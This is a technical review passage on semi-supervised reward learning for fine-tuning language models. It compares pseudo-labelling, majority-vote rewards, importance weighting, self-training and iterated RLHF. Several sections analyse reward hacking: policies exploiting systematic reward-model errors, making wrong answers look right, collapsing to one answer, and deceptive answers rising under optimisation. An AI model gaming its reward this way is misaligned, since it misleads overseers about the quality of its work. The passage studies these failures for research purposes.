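All the methods chose the best version of the policy using the correct answers to about 2,200 additional validation questions, twice the number of labelled training questions. The real label budget was therefore larger than 20%.

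### Random errors and errors that the policy seeks out

To see how much wrong rewards matter, Luo and colleagues flipped each predicted reward with probability *p* while training the smaller model. The rewards for labelled questions stayed correct. If the network predicts a reward r̂ of 0 or 1, the expected reward after flipping is

$$(1-p)\,\hat r + p\,(1-\hat r) = p + (1-2p)\,\hat r .$$

With *p* at 30%, outputs that the network classifies as correct still receive an average reward of 0.7, and the others 0.3, so the policy can learn from the difference. The score fell by only 0.72 points. With *p* at 50%, both kinds of output receive 0.5 on average, so the rewards are random. The score fell by 1.01 points, to 67.09.

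This is surprising because 67.09 is still 4.37 points better than training on the labelled questions alone. About four-fifths of MemReward's gain on this model therefore remained when the predicted rewards carried no information. Luo and colleagues credit the correct rewards on labelled questions and the averaging within groups, but neither explains why coin-toss rewards should work better than leaving the unlabelled questions out. One possible reason is overfitting. With the reported batch size and number of steps, the labelled-only policy would have trained on each question about 47 times, compared with about nine times when it had all the questions. Luo and colleagues ran this test only on the smaller model, so it is unclear how much of the larger model's gain came from the predictions.

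A policy that learns well despite randomly flipped rewards may still fail when the errors are systematic. Random flips are equally likely for every style of output, so the policy can't get more favourable errors by changing its behaviour. But if some feature of the output systematically causes favourable errors, the policy can get more of them by producing that feature more often.

For example, suppose the network marks as correct every wrong answer that ends with a confident "check" of the result, and 2% of outputs are such answers. If one appears in a group of eight and the network marks the other seven as wrong, its reward is about 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average, so GRPO makes it more likely. If training raises the share of such answers to 50%, the network mislabels at least half of all outputs. If its errors were random flips instead, the error rate would stay the same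 whatever the policy did.

The higher flip rates give some idea of the damage that consistent errors can do. With *p* at 70%, outputs that the network classifies as wrong get the higher reward on average, and the score fell to 58.10. At 90% it was 47.10. Both scores are worse than training on labelled questions alone, so correct rewards on a fifth of the questions didn't protect the policy from rewards that were usually wrong on the rest. Luo and colleagues say their study doesn't cover systematic bias or exploitation by the policy.

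### What stable accuracy can hide

Luo and colleagues also tracked the frozen network's accuracy over 410 training steps of the larger model. Accuracy was 74.9% in the first third of training, 76.1% in the second and 77.3% in the last, which they take as a sign that the network remained reliable. All three figures are lower than the 83.8% the network reached on a held-out test set.

However, the trained policy answered about 77% of the test questions correctly. If it did about as well on the training questions, a network that approved every output would also have been about 77% accurate by the end. Accuracy can therefore stay the same while the network stops distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones. The following figures, invented for illustration, show how this could happen with 1,000 outputs at each stage:

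| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs approved | 380 of 500 | 750 of 750 |
| Wrong outputs approved | 120 of 500 | 240 of 250 |
| Overall accuracy | 76% | 76% |

The network approves 24% of the wrong outputs early on and 96% later, because the policy has learned to make its mistakes look right. The policy's true accuracy also rises, from 50% to 75%, so accuracy alone would not alert the developer. The developer would have to measure what share of wrong outputs the network approves, which requires true labels for the current policy's outputs.

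Overall accuracy can also hide errors among the highest-scoring outputs at a single point in training. MemReward's network classified 86.1% of outputs on validation questions correctly, but 28% of the outputs it approved were wrong. Correctly rejecting many bad outputs raises overall accuracy without making the approvals more reliable. Approvals matter most for the policy because it learns to produce more outputs like the approved ones.

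When Luo and colleagues trained the network only on general-knowledge questions, it was still 84.4% accurate on maths outputs, so it may rely partly on general signs of a good answer. This transfer is useful when maths labels are scarce. But if the signs are things like orderly reasoning, a policy could learn to produce them without getting more answers right.

### Pseudo-labels from an agent's past behaviour

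An older study, *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022), did train the reward model on the policy's unlabelled behaviour. It taught simulated robots to walk, run and handle objects. A program with access to the true reward, instead of a human judge, compared pairs of short segments of behaviour. The unlabelled segments came from the agent's replay buffer, its store of past experience.

In each round of reward learning, Park and colleagues had the reward model predict which segment in an unlabelled pair was better. The model trained on that pseudo-label only if the predicted probability was above 0.99, or 0.999 on some tasks. They used about ten times as many unlabelled pairs as labelled ones. They also cropped the segments at random, assuming that a judge would still prefer the same one.

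On a window-opening task, SURF matched an agent trained on the true reward using 400 comparisons, while the same algorithm without pseudo-labels or cropping needed about 2,500. SURF improved results on all six object-handling tasks and matched the true-reward agent on four of them. On a walking task, pseudo-labels helped even without cropping. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 worsened results, and very large batches of unlabelled pairs slightly reduced performance, perhaps because the reward model overfitted to its own labels.

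Park and colleagues measured the true reward throughout, so these gains are real improvements in behaviour. The set-up was favourable, though. The reward model kept receiving new comparisons, which could correct flaws the agent had found in the reward, and the researchers chose pairs on which three versions of the model disagreed. The replay buffer also contained behaviour from earlier stages of training, including an initial period of exploration without any reward, so the latest policy's behaviour didn't dominate it. The comparisons came from a program that, unlike a person, never made mistakes.

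### A policy that labels its own responses

In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with DPO on 2,000 human-labelled comparisons, 3.3% of a large preference dataset, and used no new human labels after that. They then ran three rounds of self-labelling on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. In each round, the policy wrote two responses to every prompt and chose the one with the higher learned reward. This reward was β times the logarithm of the factor by which preference training had changed the response's probability.

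For example, suppose the first 2,000 comparisons made the policy twice as likely to write a certain long response and half as likely to write a short one. At β = 0.1, Kim and colleagues' value, the rewards differ by 0.14, which gives a predicted probability of 53% that a judge prefers the long response. The method still labels the long response the winner, and the next round of training raises its probability further. Kim and colleagues soften the least confident 10% of labels, but they judge confidence with an extrapolated version of the same policy, which probably shares many of its errors.

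GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with GPT-4's own. The self-labelled policy won 21.1% of comparisons, against 7.7% for a policy trained only on the 2,000 labels. After a statistical correction for length, the figures were 15.4% and 9.0%. The method still helped, but the correction removed more than half of the apparent gain. With a different model, Llama 3, self-labelling raised the uncorrected win rate by 9.5 points and the corrected one by only 0.9.

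The last round may show the same problem. The ordinary win rate rose from 19.9% to 21.1%, while the corrected rate fell from 16.2% to 15.4%. This drop is smaller than the differences between runs with different starting labels, so it could be chance, but it would also be expected if the policy were starting to reinforce its own tendency to write long responses.

A frozen reward model from another source did worse than the policy's own judgements. Kim and colleagues suspect that the new responses had moved too far from that model's training data, whereas the policy's own reward changes along with its responses. But the policy updates its reward using labels it generated itself, which contain no new information about what people prefer. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* warns that this kind of repeated self-labelling may amplify errors. Kim and colleagues didn't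 collect human judgements of the final responses, so their results can't establish whether this happened in their experiments.

### Majority votes and how they collapse

Some methods use no labels. In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, the policy answers each question many times and the most common final answer counts as correct. Outputs with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Because the method needs no labels, a model can train on the test questions. The trained policies did better than a majority vote among the original model's answers, and almost as well as policies trained on the correct answers.

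The labels change during training because they come from a new vote among the policy's answers at every step. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) studied whether training this way can sustain improvement, and later work cites it as evidence that such training can collapse.

Early gains can hide a growing problem. Suppose the most common answer to each question starts with 60% of the votes and one other answer has the remaining 40%. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference, then by the exponential formula with β = 1, the odds of the most common answer are multiplied by e each round. Its share rises to 80%, 92% and then 97%.

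If the majority answer is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the other answer is right on the remaining 30, the policy's accuracy rises from 54% to 69%. But on those 30 questions, the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 3%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1 whether or not it is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round until an external tool checks the answers.

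In this calculation, accuracy can't exceed 70%, the accuracy of the first majority vote. *TTRL* did better than its first vote, probably because what a policy learns on one question can change the vote on another. But errors can spread between questions in the same way. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* trained a 3-billion-parameter model on science questions, and by step 846 the model was answering "0" to quite different problems. In one of them, it correctly calculated in its reasoning that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, but still gave 0 as its final answer. All of its outputs agreed, so each earned the full reward.

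Majority voting relies on a cluster assumption. It groups outputs by their final answer and labels the largest cluster as correct. In a fixed pool, the size of a cluster can be good evidence, because mistakes tend to scatter over many wrong answers. But during training, the policy controls the size of the clusters and earns more reward as the largest one grows. It can satisfy the assumption just by making its outputs agree, which is easy if it gives the same answer to every question. The size of the cluster is then no evidence that the answer is right.

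*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards the majority answer only when the majority is strong, because rewarding weak majorities amplifies noise, and adds negative labels to rule out other answers. This could help early in training, but a collapsed policy produces very strong majorities, which would still be rewarded. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that majority voting discards all other answers, which may include the correct one.

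There is still no agreed account of when this kind of training works. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain why majority-vote rewards can often replace verified ones, but calls the general question unsettled and notes that some reported gains may come from spurious rewards or from test questions already in a model's training data. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) likewise finds no formal framework for deciding when to trust the votes.

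### Labelled problems as an anchor

One possible remedy is to mix in some problems with known answers. *TraPO* tested this with a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Training on 1,000 labelled problems gave an average score of 39.4 on six maths tests. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems with majority-vote rewards gave 39.2, so the extra problems didn't help.

Labels alone don't remove the incentive to collapse. If a quarter of the problems have labels, a policy that answers 0 to everything earns almost nothing on those and the full reward on the rest, or about 0.75 on average. A policy that is right on half of the labelled problems and whose answers agree 70% of the time on the others earns 0.65. The labelled problems do push the policy towards correct reasoning, which may keep it from collapsing even though collapse would earn a higher reward.

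*TraPO* selects which unlabelled problems to use. In each pass through the data, it records the share of correct outputs for each labelled problem and the share of outputs that agree with the majority for each unlabelled problem. It then computes the cosine similarity between each unlabelled problem's record and the average record of the trusted problems, and keeps the unlabelled problems with the highest similarity. Training starts on labelled problems only, which form the initial trusted set, and the selected unlabelled problems join that set later.

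For example, suppose the labelled problems' average success rate rises from 30% to 50% and then 70%. An unlabelled problem on which agreement rises from 35% to 50% and then 65% has a similarity of over 0.99. If agreement instead falls from 70% to 50% and then 30%, the similarity is 0.81. The method can't directly detect a wrong answer. If the votes for a wrong answer also rise from 30% to 50% and then 70%, the similarity is exactly 1. When the researchers used the correct answers to compute the unlabelled problems' records, accuracy was more than 40 percentage points higher on the 10% of problems with the highest similarity than on the 10% with the lowest. With the vote-based records the method actually uses, they report a strong positive correlation between similarity and accuracy.

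With this selection, the 3,000 unlabelled problems raised the score from 39.4 to 42.6. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, *TraPO* scored 45.6, compared with 45.5 for a model trained on 45,000 labelled problems. But training on the 4,000 labelled problems alone gave 43.1, so most of the benefit of labels came from the first few thousand.

*TraPO* also worked on Llama 3.1. It kept improving, whereas training without labels collapsed within tens of steps. This is fairly direct evidence that labelled problems and careful selection can together prevent collapse, although the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

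Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) applied a similar mixture to fact-checking in *DECOMPOSERL*. Their policy breaks a claim into questions, answers them from a document and decides whether the document supports the claim. Trained with true verdicts for 10% of 5,464 claims and majority votes for the rest, it scored 84.6% on claims from familiar sources, compared with 83.7% for the untrained model and 86.3% when trained with all the true verdicts. The main comparison doesn't include a policy trained only on the labelled tenth, so it is unclear whether the unlabelled claims helped. A frozen language model also scored the quality of the policy's questions, and Roy Dipta and colleagues warn that the policy may inherit that judge's blind spots under sustained optimisation.

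### True rewards on new outputs

The experiments differ most in whether the policy kept receiving true rewards for its latest outputs:

| Study | Labels | Inferred rewards | True rewards on new outputs | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 20% of questions | Frozen network | Yes, for labelled questions | Correct answers |
| Park and colleagues | 400 comparisons on one task | Reward model, updated | Yes, through new comparisons | True reward |
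| *TraPO* | 1,000 or 4,000 problems | Majority votes, updated | Yes, for labelled problems | Correct answers |
| Roy Dipta and colleagues | 10% of claims | Votes and a frozen judge | Yes, for labelled claims | Correct verdicts |
| Kim and colleagues | 2,000 comparisons | The policy itself, updated | No | GPT-4's judgements |
| *TTRL* | None | Majority votes, updated | No | Correct answers |

The clear collapses occurred in training without any true rewards. When training kept some true rewards, the policies improved, and the best methods came close to full supervision. The studies used different models and tasks, so this pattern doesn't come from a controlled comparison. Nor does it show that the inferred rewards caused most of the improvement, since MemReward also did well with rewards set by coin toss.

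The runs were short. Luo and colleagues stopped after 410 steps, and Kim and colleagues after three rounds. By comparison, the science model was answering 0 to different problems after 846 steps. Most of the language models were also fairly small, with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Larger policies may be better at finding errors in a reward, but larger reward models may also make fewer errors.

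Label counts from tasks with checkable answers understate how many labels would be needed for tasks that require human judgement. One correct answer to a maths problem can be used to score any number of outputs. With batches of 128 questions and eight outputs per question, the MemReward policy would have received about 84,000 true rewards during training, from about 1,100 labelled questions. A summary has no answer key, so a person would have to judge each new output. Labelling 20% of the outputs in a run of that length would take more judgements than the 64,832 comparisons in the released summarisation dataset.

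Of these methods, only SURF trained a separate reward model on pseudo-labels for the policy's own outputs, and it used simulated robots and a judge that never made mistakes. A comparable test for a language model would retrain the reward model on its own labels for the policy's latest responses, continue well beyond a few hundred steps, and have people judge a sample of responses at every stage.

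## Reweighting and retraining as the policy shifts

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs become less like those that people judged. Developers can give more weight to the old labelled outputs that are most similar to the policy's current ones, train the reward model on the current outputs without labels, or have people judge them.

### Why more labels of the old kind don't help

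*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Johannes Ackermann, Takashi Ishida and Masashi Sugiyama, argues that standard training can go wrong even with unlimited labels on the reference policy's outputs. A reward model generally can't represent people's preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the labelled outputs. Once the policy changes, a different approximation is usually best for its new outputs. More labels on the reference policy's outputs only bring the reward model closer to the first approximation, so statisticians would call it an inconsistent estimate of the second.

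For example, suppose a summary of *x* words has a true reward of −((*x* − 40)/10)², so the ideal length is 40 words. The reward model can only fit a straight line to length. The reference policy's summary lengths are normally distributed, with a mean of 30 words and a standard deviation of 10. Most of these summaries are too short, so the best-fitting line rises by 0.2 points per word. By the exponential formula, a policy trained on this line at β = 1 writes summaries that average 50 words. Most of these are too long, so the best-fitting line for them falls by 0.2 points per word.

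A reward model flexible enough to fit the curve would avoid this problem, as long as the labels included enough long summaries.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting refits the reward model to the current policy's outputs using only the old labels. The probability of a labelled comparison is the probability of the prompt, times the policy's probability of writing each response, times the probability of the judge's choice. Replacing the reference policy with the current policy π changes only the probabilities of the two responses, so the ratio of new to old probability is

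$$w(x,y_1,y_2) = \frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)\,\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)} .$$

If training has made one response three times as likely and the other response half as likely, the comparison's weight is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Multiplying each comparison's loss by its weight gives, on average, the loss the reward model would have on fresh comparisons from the current policy. This assumes that the prompts stay the same and that the judge would make the same choice whichever policy wrote the responses. In the length example, reweighting turns the rising line into a falling one without new labels.

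For the optimal policy, the weights are exponential in the learned reward. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise treats evaluating a reward model by the policy it induces as an exponentially weighted prediction problem on the reference policy's outputs.

The weights become very uneven as the policy moves away, so a few labels dominate the fit. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted labels would give the same precision:

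$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \;\approx\; \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]} .$$

The approximation holds for large samples because the average weight is 1. For labels on single responses, the weight is exp(r̂/β)/*Z*. If the learned reward is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², the average of exp(*t* r̂) is exp(*t*²σ²/2), which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[w^2] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{2\hat r/\beta}\big]}{Z^2} = \frac{e^{2\sigma^2/\beta^2}}{e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}} = e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2}.$$

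In the earlier example with independent normal errors, the learned reward has a variance of 2, so the effective share of the labels is exp(−2/β²). This means 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 1,350 at β = 1 and about 3 at β = 0.5.

Reweighting works less well for comparisons because each one needs a weight for both responses, which squares the share. At β = 1, 10,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 180 fresh ones. At β = 0.5, matching a single fresh comparison would take about nine million. 𝔼[*w*²] − 1 is the chi-square divergence, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses it to analyse how reward errors carry over to a new policy.

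Reweighting also can't supply examples that are missing from the labelled data. In the earlier example, optimisation at β = 0.5 raised the share of deceptive answers from 0.1% to 19.8%, so each labelled deceptive answer would get a weight of about 198. A set of 1,000 labelled reference answers has a 37% chance of containing none, and then no weighting would reveal the problem. If it contains exactly one, its label carries about a fifth of the total weight.

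### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

Ackermann and colleagues turned importance weighting into a training method, OCRM. Ideally, the reward model would be refitted after every policy update, but that would take far too much computation. OCRM works in stages instead:

1. Train the reward model on labelled comparisons from the reference policy.
2. Train the policy against it for 100,000 samples.
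3. Calculate the weights for the current policy, and retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with those weights.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, then repeat from step 2.

A larger reward model with 8 billion parameters stood in for the human judge. It labelled about 278,000 pairs of responses, and later compared the trained policies' responses with reference ones. These were the percentages of comparisons that each policy won:

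| Task and model | Standard training | OCRM, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three runs, and each of the others comes from a single run. The gains were large for summaries and modest for chat. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate also rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%.

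However, the weights probably did not produce these gains. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that grows in proportion to the largest weight, and note that uneven weights make the estimate noisy. In the language experiments they therefore capped the probability ratio at 10 and raised the result to the power 0.001. With these settings, no comparison can have a weight above 1.003, and one that has become a million times less likely still has a weight of 0.986. Retraining therefore weighted all comparisons almost equally, much as the original training had.

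In one set of runs on summaries, updating the reference for the KL penalty accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. Standard training won 59.6% of comparisons, standard training with the updated reference won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. The rest of the gain might come from the retrained reward models having different random errors from the first, which would make it harder for the policy to keep exploiting the same ones. Retraining with exactly equal weights would test this, but the ablations don't include it.

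The correction worked in a much smaller experiment with two-dimensional actions, a very simple reward model and unflattened weights. The policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages, while standard training stalled.

OCRM also requires the probability of each labelled response under the policy that generated it. Developers can calculate this for responses they sampled, but usually not for text written by people or for public datasets that combine many models' outputs. Weighted preference optimisation, an earlier method, uses only the current policy's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this is correct only if the original policy gave every response the same probability.

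### Selecting labelled pairs that resemble the policy's outputs

A simpler approach avoids probabilities by selecting old comparisons that look like the policy's current outputs. Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, had a small language model, GPT-2 medium, answer prompts from an existing preference dataset. They compared its answers with the dataset's responses using embeddings that capture style, and retrained the reward model on 2,000 closely matching pairs. This amounts to crude importance weighting, with each pair weighted 1 or 0.

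Four selection rules were tried for two rounds each, with another language model as the judge. The resulting policies won 53% to 59% of comparisons with a policy whose reward model had learned from 2,000 random pairs, and 41% to 55% with one whose reward model had learned from 75,000. Selection therefore seems to make a small number of labels more useful, but it is unclear which rule works best, because the rule that won 59% in the first test won only 41% in the second.

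The method also depends on the dataset containing suitable pairs. When a policy has been heavily optimised, even the closest pairs may be quite different from its outputs, and a match in style doesn't guarantee that the labels cover the same errors.

### Reward Learning on Policy

A developer can also retrain the reward model on the policy's own outputs without having anyone judge them. *West-of-N* (2024) describes a simple version: the existing preference model labels pairs of the policy's responses, and a new reward model trains on these and the trusted pairs. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) develops two alternatives. Both retrain the reward model once and then train a new policy, starting from the reference policy.

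The first, RLP-UML, treats two responses to the same prompt as two views of the same information. It trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what the responses share and discard the rest, which could make the model less sensitive to superficial differences. But a reward model has to distinguish good responses from bad ones to the same prompt, so the discarded differences may include quality. Only the human comparisons, which remain in the training data, train the model to keep differences in quality.

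The second, RLP-SPG, generates labels in three steps:

1. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt, and a language model groups those with the same meaning.
2. If the largest group contains at least half of the responses, the method keeps the prompt. Otherwise it discards it.
3. The response with the highest learned reward in the largest group becomes the winner, and a random response from another group becomes the loser.

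Like majority voting, RLP-SPG assumes that the most common answer is the best one, which makes it less reliable once training changes which answers are common. It also tends to reject open-ended prompts.

The labels agreed with a simulated annotator 59% of the time, compared with 56% for the existing reward model's labels on pairs of responses and 50% for guessing. If the errors were random, about 30 labels with 59% accuracy would carry as much information as one correct label. The errors are unlikely to be random, because the preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449. Longer responses may sometimes be better, but these labels could also strengthen a bias towards length.

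Human judges preferred the RLP-SPG policy's responses to those of a reference model 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for RLP-UML and 55.1% for standard training. With 805 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of more than three points, so the differences could be due to chance. Simulated judges gave RLP-SPG a slightly larger advantage over standard training, 50.2% to 46.8%.

Ackermann and colleagues later tested their own implementation of RLP-SPG. It did worse than standard training in three of four comparisons and slightly better in the fourth. On summaries with Qwen 2.5, for instance, it scored 72.8%, compared with 80.5% for standard training. Details of their implementation may explain some of the gap, but the results give little reason to expect a reliable benefit.

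This fits the earlier argument that a policy's outputs add no evidence about the true reward. Any improvement has to come from the cluster assumption or from knowledge already in the models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports better results from giving the reward model the policy's internal activations during training. The activations help the reward model track changes in the policy, but they don't provide new judgements.

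Outside checks can add evidence. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained reward models for captions and images without human preference labels. Benchmark accuracy levelled off no matter what the researchers changed in training. Only supervision from lightweight verifiers that checked the policy's own candidates improved results when the reward models were used.

### Gradual self-training

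Retraining without new labels has worked better when the data change gradually. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) trained a classifier on labelled portraits of high-school students from 1905 to 1935. They then worked forward through unlabelled portraits from later decades, using the current classifier to label each period's photographs and training a new classifier on those labels. Accuracy on the latest photographs reached 84%, compared with 77% when they adapted the original classifier directly to those photographs. For handwritten digits that slowly rotated by up to 60 degrees, accuracy was 88% with gradual retraining and 33% with direct adaptation.

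The idea is that a good classifier leaves a margin between its boundary and the data. If the data move by less than the margin, the old classifier still labels them correctly. Training on those labels then restores the margin before the next step. The proof requires four conditions:

- At every step, some linear classifier separates most of the data with a margin of at least 1/*R*.
- Between steps, the points in each class move by at most ρ, which is smaller than the margin.
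- The proportion of points in each class stays the same.
- The inputs are not too large on average.

The loss after one step is then at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,(\text{previous loss}) \;+\; \alpha^* \;+\; (\text{sampling error}),$$

where α\* is the lowest loss that a classifier of this kind can reach on the new data. If the points move by half the margin, the first factor is 4. Ignoring the other terms, a loss of 1% could become 4%, 16% and then 64% in three steps. Kumar and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss really does grow exponentially, doubling every two steps. Even when all the conditions hold, therefore, self-training can't safely continue for long without new labels.

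A policy can also change in small steps, but it moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates. The bound covers the worst case, so it would hold even for this kind of drift if every response moved by less than the margin. The experiments provide little evidence of how well self-training works under such drift, because the portraits and digits changed for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

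The second condition is a more serious obstacle. Training a policy can shift probability between very different responses, even when the KL divergence between steps is small. Kumar and colleagues tested a similar change by replacing unrotated digits with fully rotated ones, a small share at each step. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, no better than adapting directly.

The example with deceptive answers shows the same problem. Deceptive answers make up 0.1% of the reference policy's bad answers and 31% of the trained policy's at β = 0.5. The condition limits how far any point can move, so a step that turns just 1% of the bad answers into deceptive ones counts as a large move unless deceptive answers closely resemble ordinary bad ones. The reward model already scores deceptive answers highest, so self-training labels them good at every step.

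The third condition also fails if training succeeds, because a better policy produces a larger share of good responses. A slow change in length could still satisfy the condition on distance if the developer saved outputs often enough, but the errors could then multiply at each step.

### New labels in each round

Iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) has people judge the latest policy's outputs, then retrains the reward model and the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied this with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, this model compared pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The reward models trained on these comparisons had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million.

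After the first round, the policy's true reward fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, each restarting from the reference policy, true reward stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between learned and true reward also narrowed, but most methods improved little after the third round and slight over-optimisation remained.

Training the reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best. Using only the latest labels, or a sample of the same size from all rounds, gave smaller gains. Part of this advantage probably comes from quantity, since the best method had 4,000 comparisons by the last round and the others had 1,000. The main experiments don't include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the reference policy, so they don't separate the effect of fresh labels from the effect of more labels. Ziegler and colleagues' earlier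 comparison on summaries suggests that fresh labels can matter.

The starting policy also mattered, and restarting from the reference policy in every round was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's policy, it over-optimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds, partly because its outputs had lost variety. Correcting the reward model therefore doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already exploited it.

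*Alignment Tampering* (2026) also found that further rounds of labelling reduced a bias that training had amplified, but made the improvement in quality smaller.

Fresh labels can correct only the errors that appear in the outputs people judge. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) warns that ordinary sampling may never find the best response if the policy gives it a low probability. Suppose one style of answer is truly one point better than another, but the reward model scores it four points lower than the other. At β = 0.5, a policy that would otherwise produce both styles equally often writes the better one about once in 3,000 answers. A sample of 1,000 answers would probably contain no examples of the better style, so the reward model would keep underrating it.

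### When repeated retraining settles

Each new reward model changes the policy, which changes the data for the next reward model. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyse this kind of feedback for any model whose predictions influence the data it later learns from. They call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it induces gives back the same model.

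Let *G*(θ) be the result of retraining on the data induced by a model with parameters θ. They prove that

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\| \;\le\; \frac{sL}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\| .$$

Here *s* measures how far the data move when the model changes, *L* limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If *sL*/γ is less than 1, retraining converges to a single stable model. If the ratio is 0.5, the distance to that model at least halves in every round. If it is 1 or more, or the loss lacks the required smoothness or curvature, retraining may never converge.

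The length example shows both outcomes. Suppose the developer fits the line in each round to fresh labels on the latest policy's summaries, then trains a new policy from the reference policy. Any change in the line's slope then causes an opposite change in the next round, 2/β times as large. At β = 4, the average length goes from 30 words to 35, 32.5 and 33.75, and settles at about 33.3. At β = 1, it goes from 30 words to 50, 10 and 90, and the swings keep growing. The labels are correct in both cases, so the weaker KL penalty causes the instability.

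Real reward models are unlikely to meet the conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that a shift in the learned reward changes the odds between two responses exponentially under the ideal policy. Wolf and colleagues used β = 0.0001, at which a shift of 0.001 would multiply those odds by about 22,000.

The Bradley-Terry loss also lacks the required curvature. It doesn't change when every score for a prompt rises by the same amount, and it becomes almost flat once the model is confident about a comparison. A quadratic penalty on the parameters would add curvature, but a neural network's loss would usually remain non-convex. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem in terms of the model's predictions instead of its parameters. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that the original theorem guarantees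 nothing if any of its assumptions fails.

Keeping old labels can make retraining steadier. In the length example at β = 1, the first two rounds of data average 30 and 50 words. A line fitted to both sets together is flat, so the next policy returns to 30 words instead of dropping to 10. This may be another reason pooling the labels worked best for Wolf and colleagues. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), fresh or accumulated real data can also stabilise other feedback loops, including the retraining of language models.

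A mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives such a result, which holds however the data respond to the deployed model. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) explains that the result applies to learners whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Choosing at random among all the models such a learner has produced is approximately stable.

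### Why a stable reward model can be wrong

Stability means only that retraining no longer changes the model. Kumar and colleagues show that when a model trains on its own predicted probabilities, its current parameters already minimise the loss. A reward model that supplies its own labels in this way is therefore stable, however inaccurate it is.

Labels from a trusted judge make stability more meaningful, because the reward model then has to fit the judge's choices on the policy's outputs as well as it can. But the reward model can still be wrong about outputs the policy rarely or never produces, such as the better style of answer that appears only once in 3,000.

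A stable model also does not necessarily have the lowest prediction error. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a forecast partly causes the outcome it predicts. With an underlying effect of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.2, retraining settles on an estimate of 0.25, although 0.33 would give a lower average error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the highest error of any model.

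Minimising prediction error is the wrong goal for reward learning, because a reward model that led the policy to give the same poor answer to every prompt could predict the judge's scores perfectly. A developer therefore has to track the true reward of the policy's outputs as well as the reward model's accuracy.

The choice of KL reference also affects where retraining settles. In the length example at β = 4, penalising departures from the original policy keeps the average length at 33.3 words. If each policy becomes the reference for the next, as in OCRM, the average rises to 35, 37.5 and then 38.75, approaching the ideal of 40. This improvement requires fresh labels to correct the line in every round. If an error goes uncorrected, moving the reference compounds its effect, as in the earlier example where an overrated style displaced an equally good one.

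### Comparing the methods

| Method | New labels | Probabilities needed | Weakness under strong optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | None | Current policy and the policy that wrote the labelled outputs | Few labels keep any real weight |
| Selecting similar pairs | None | None | The dataset may contain no close matches |
| Reward Learning on Policy | None | None | Common meanings increasingly reflect the old reward |
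| Gradual self-training | None | None | Errors multiply, and large jumps break its conditions |
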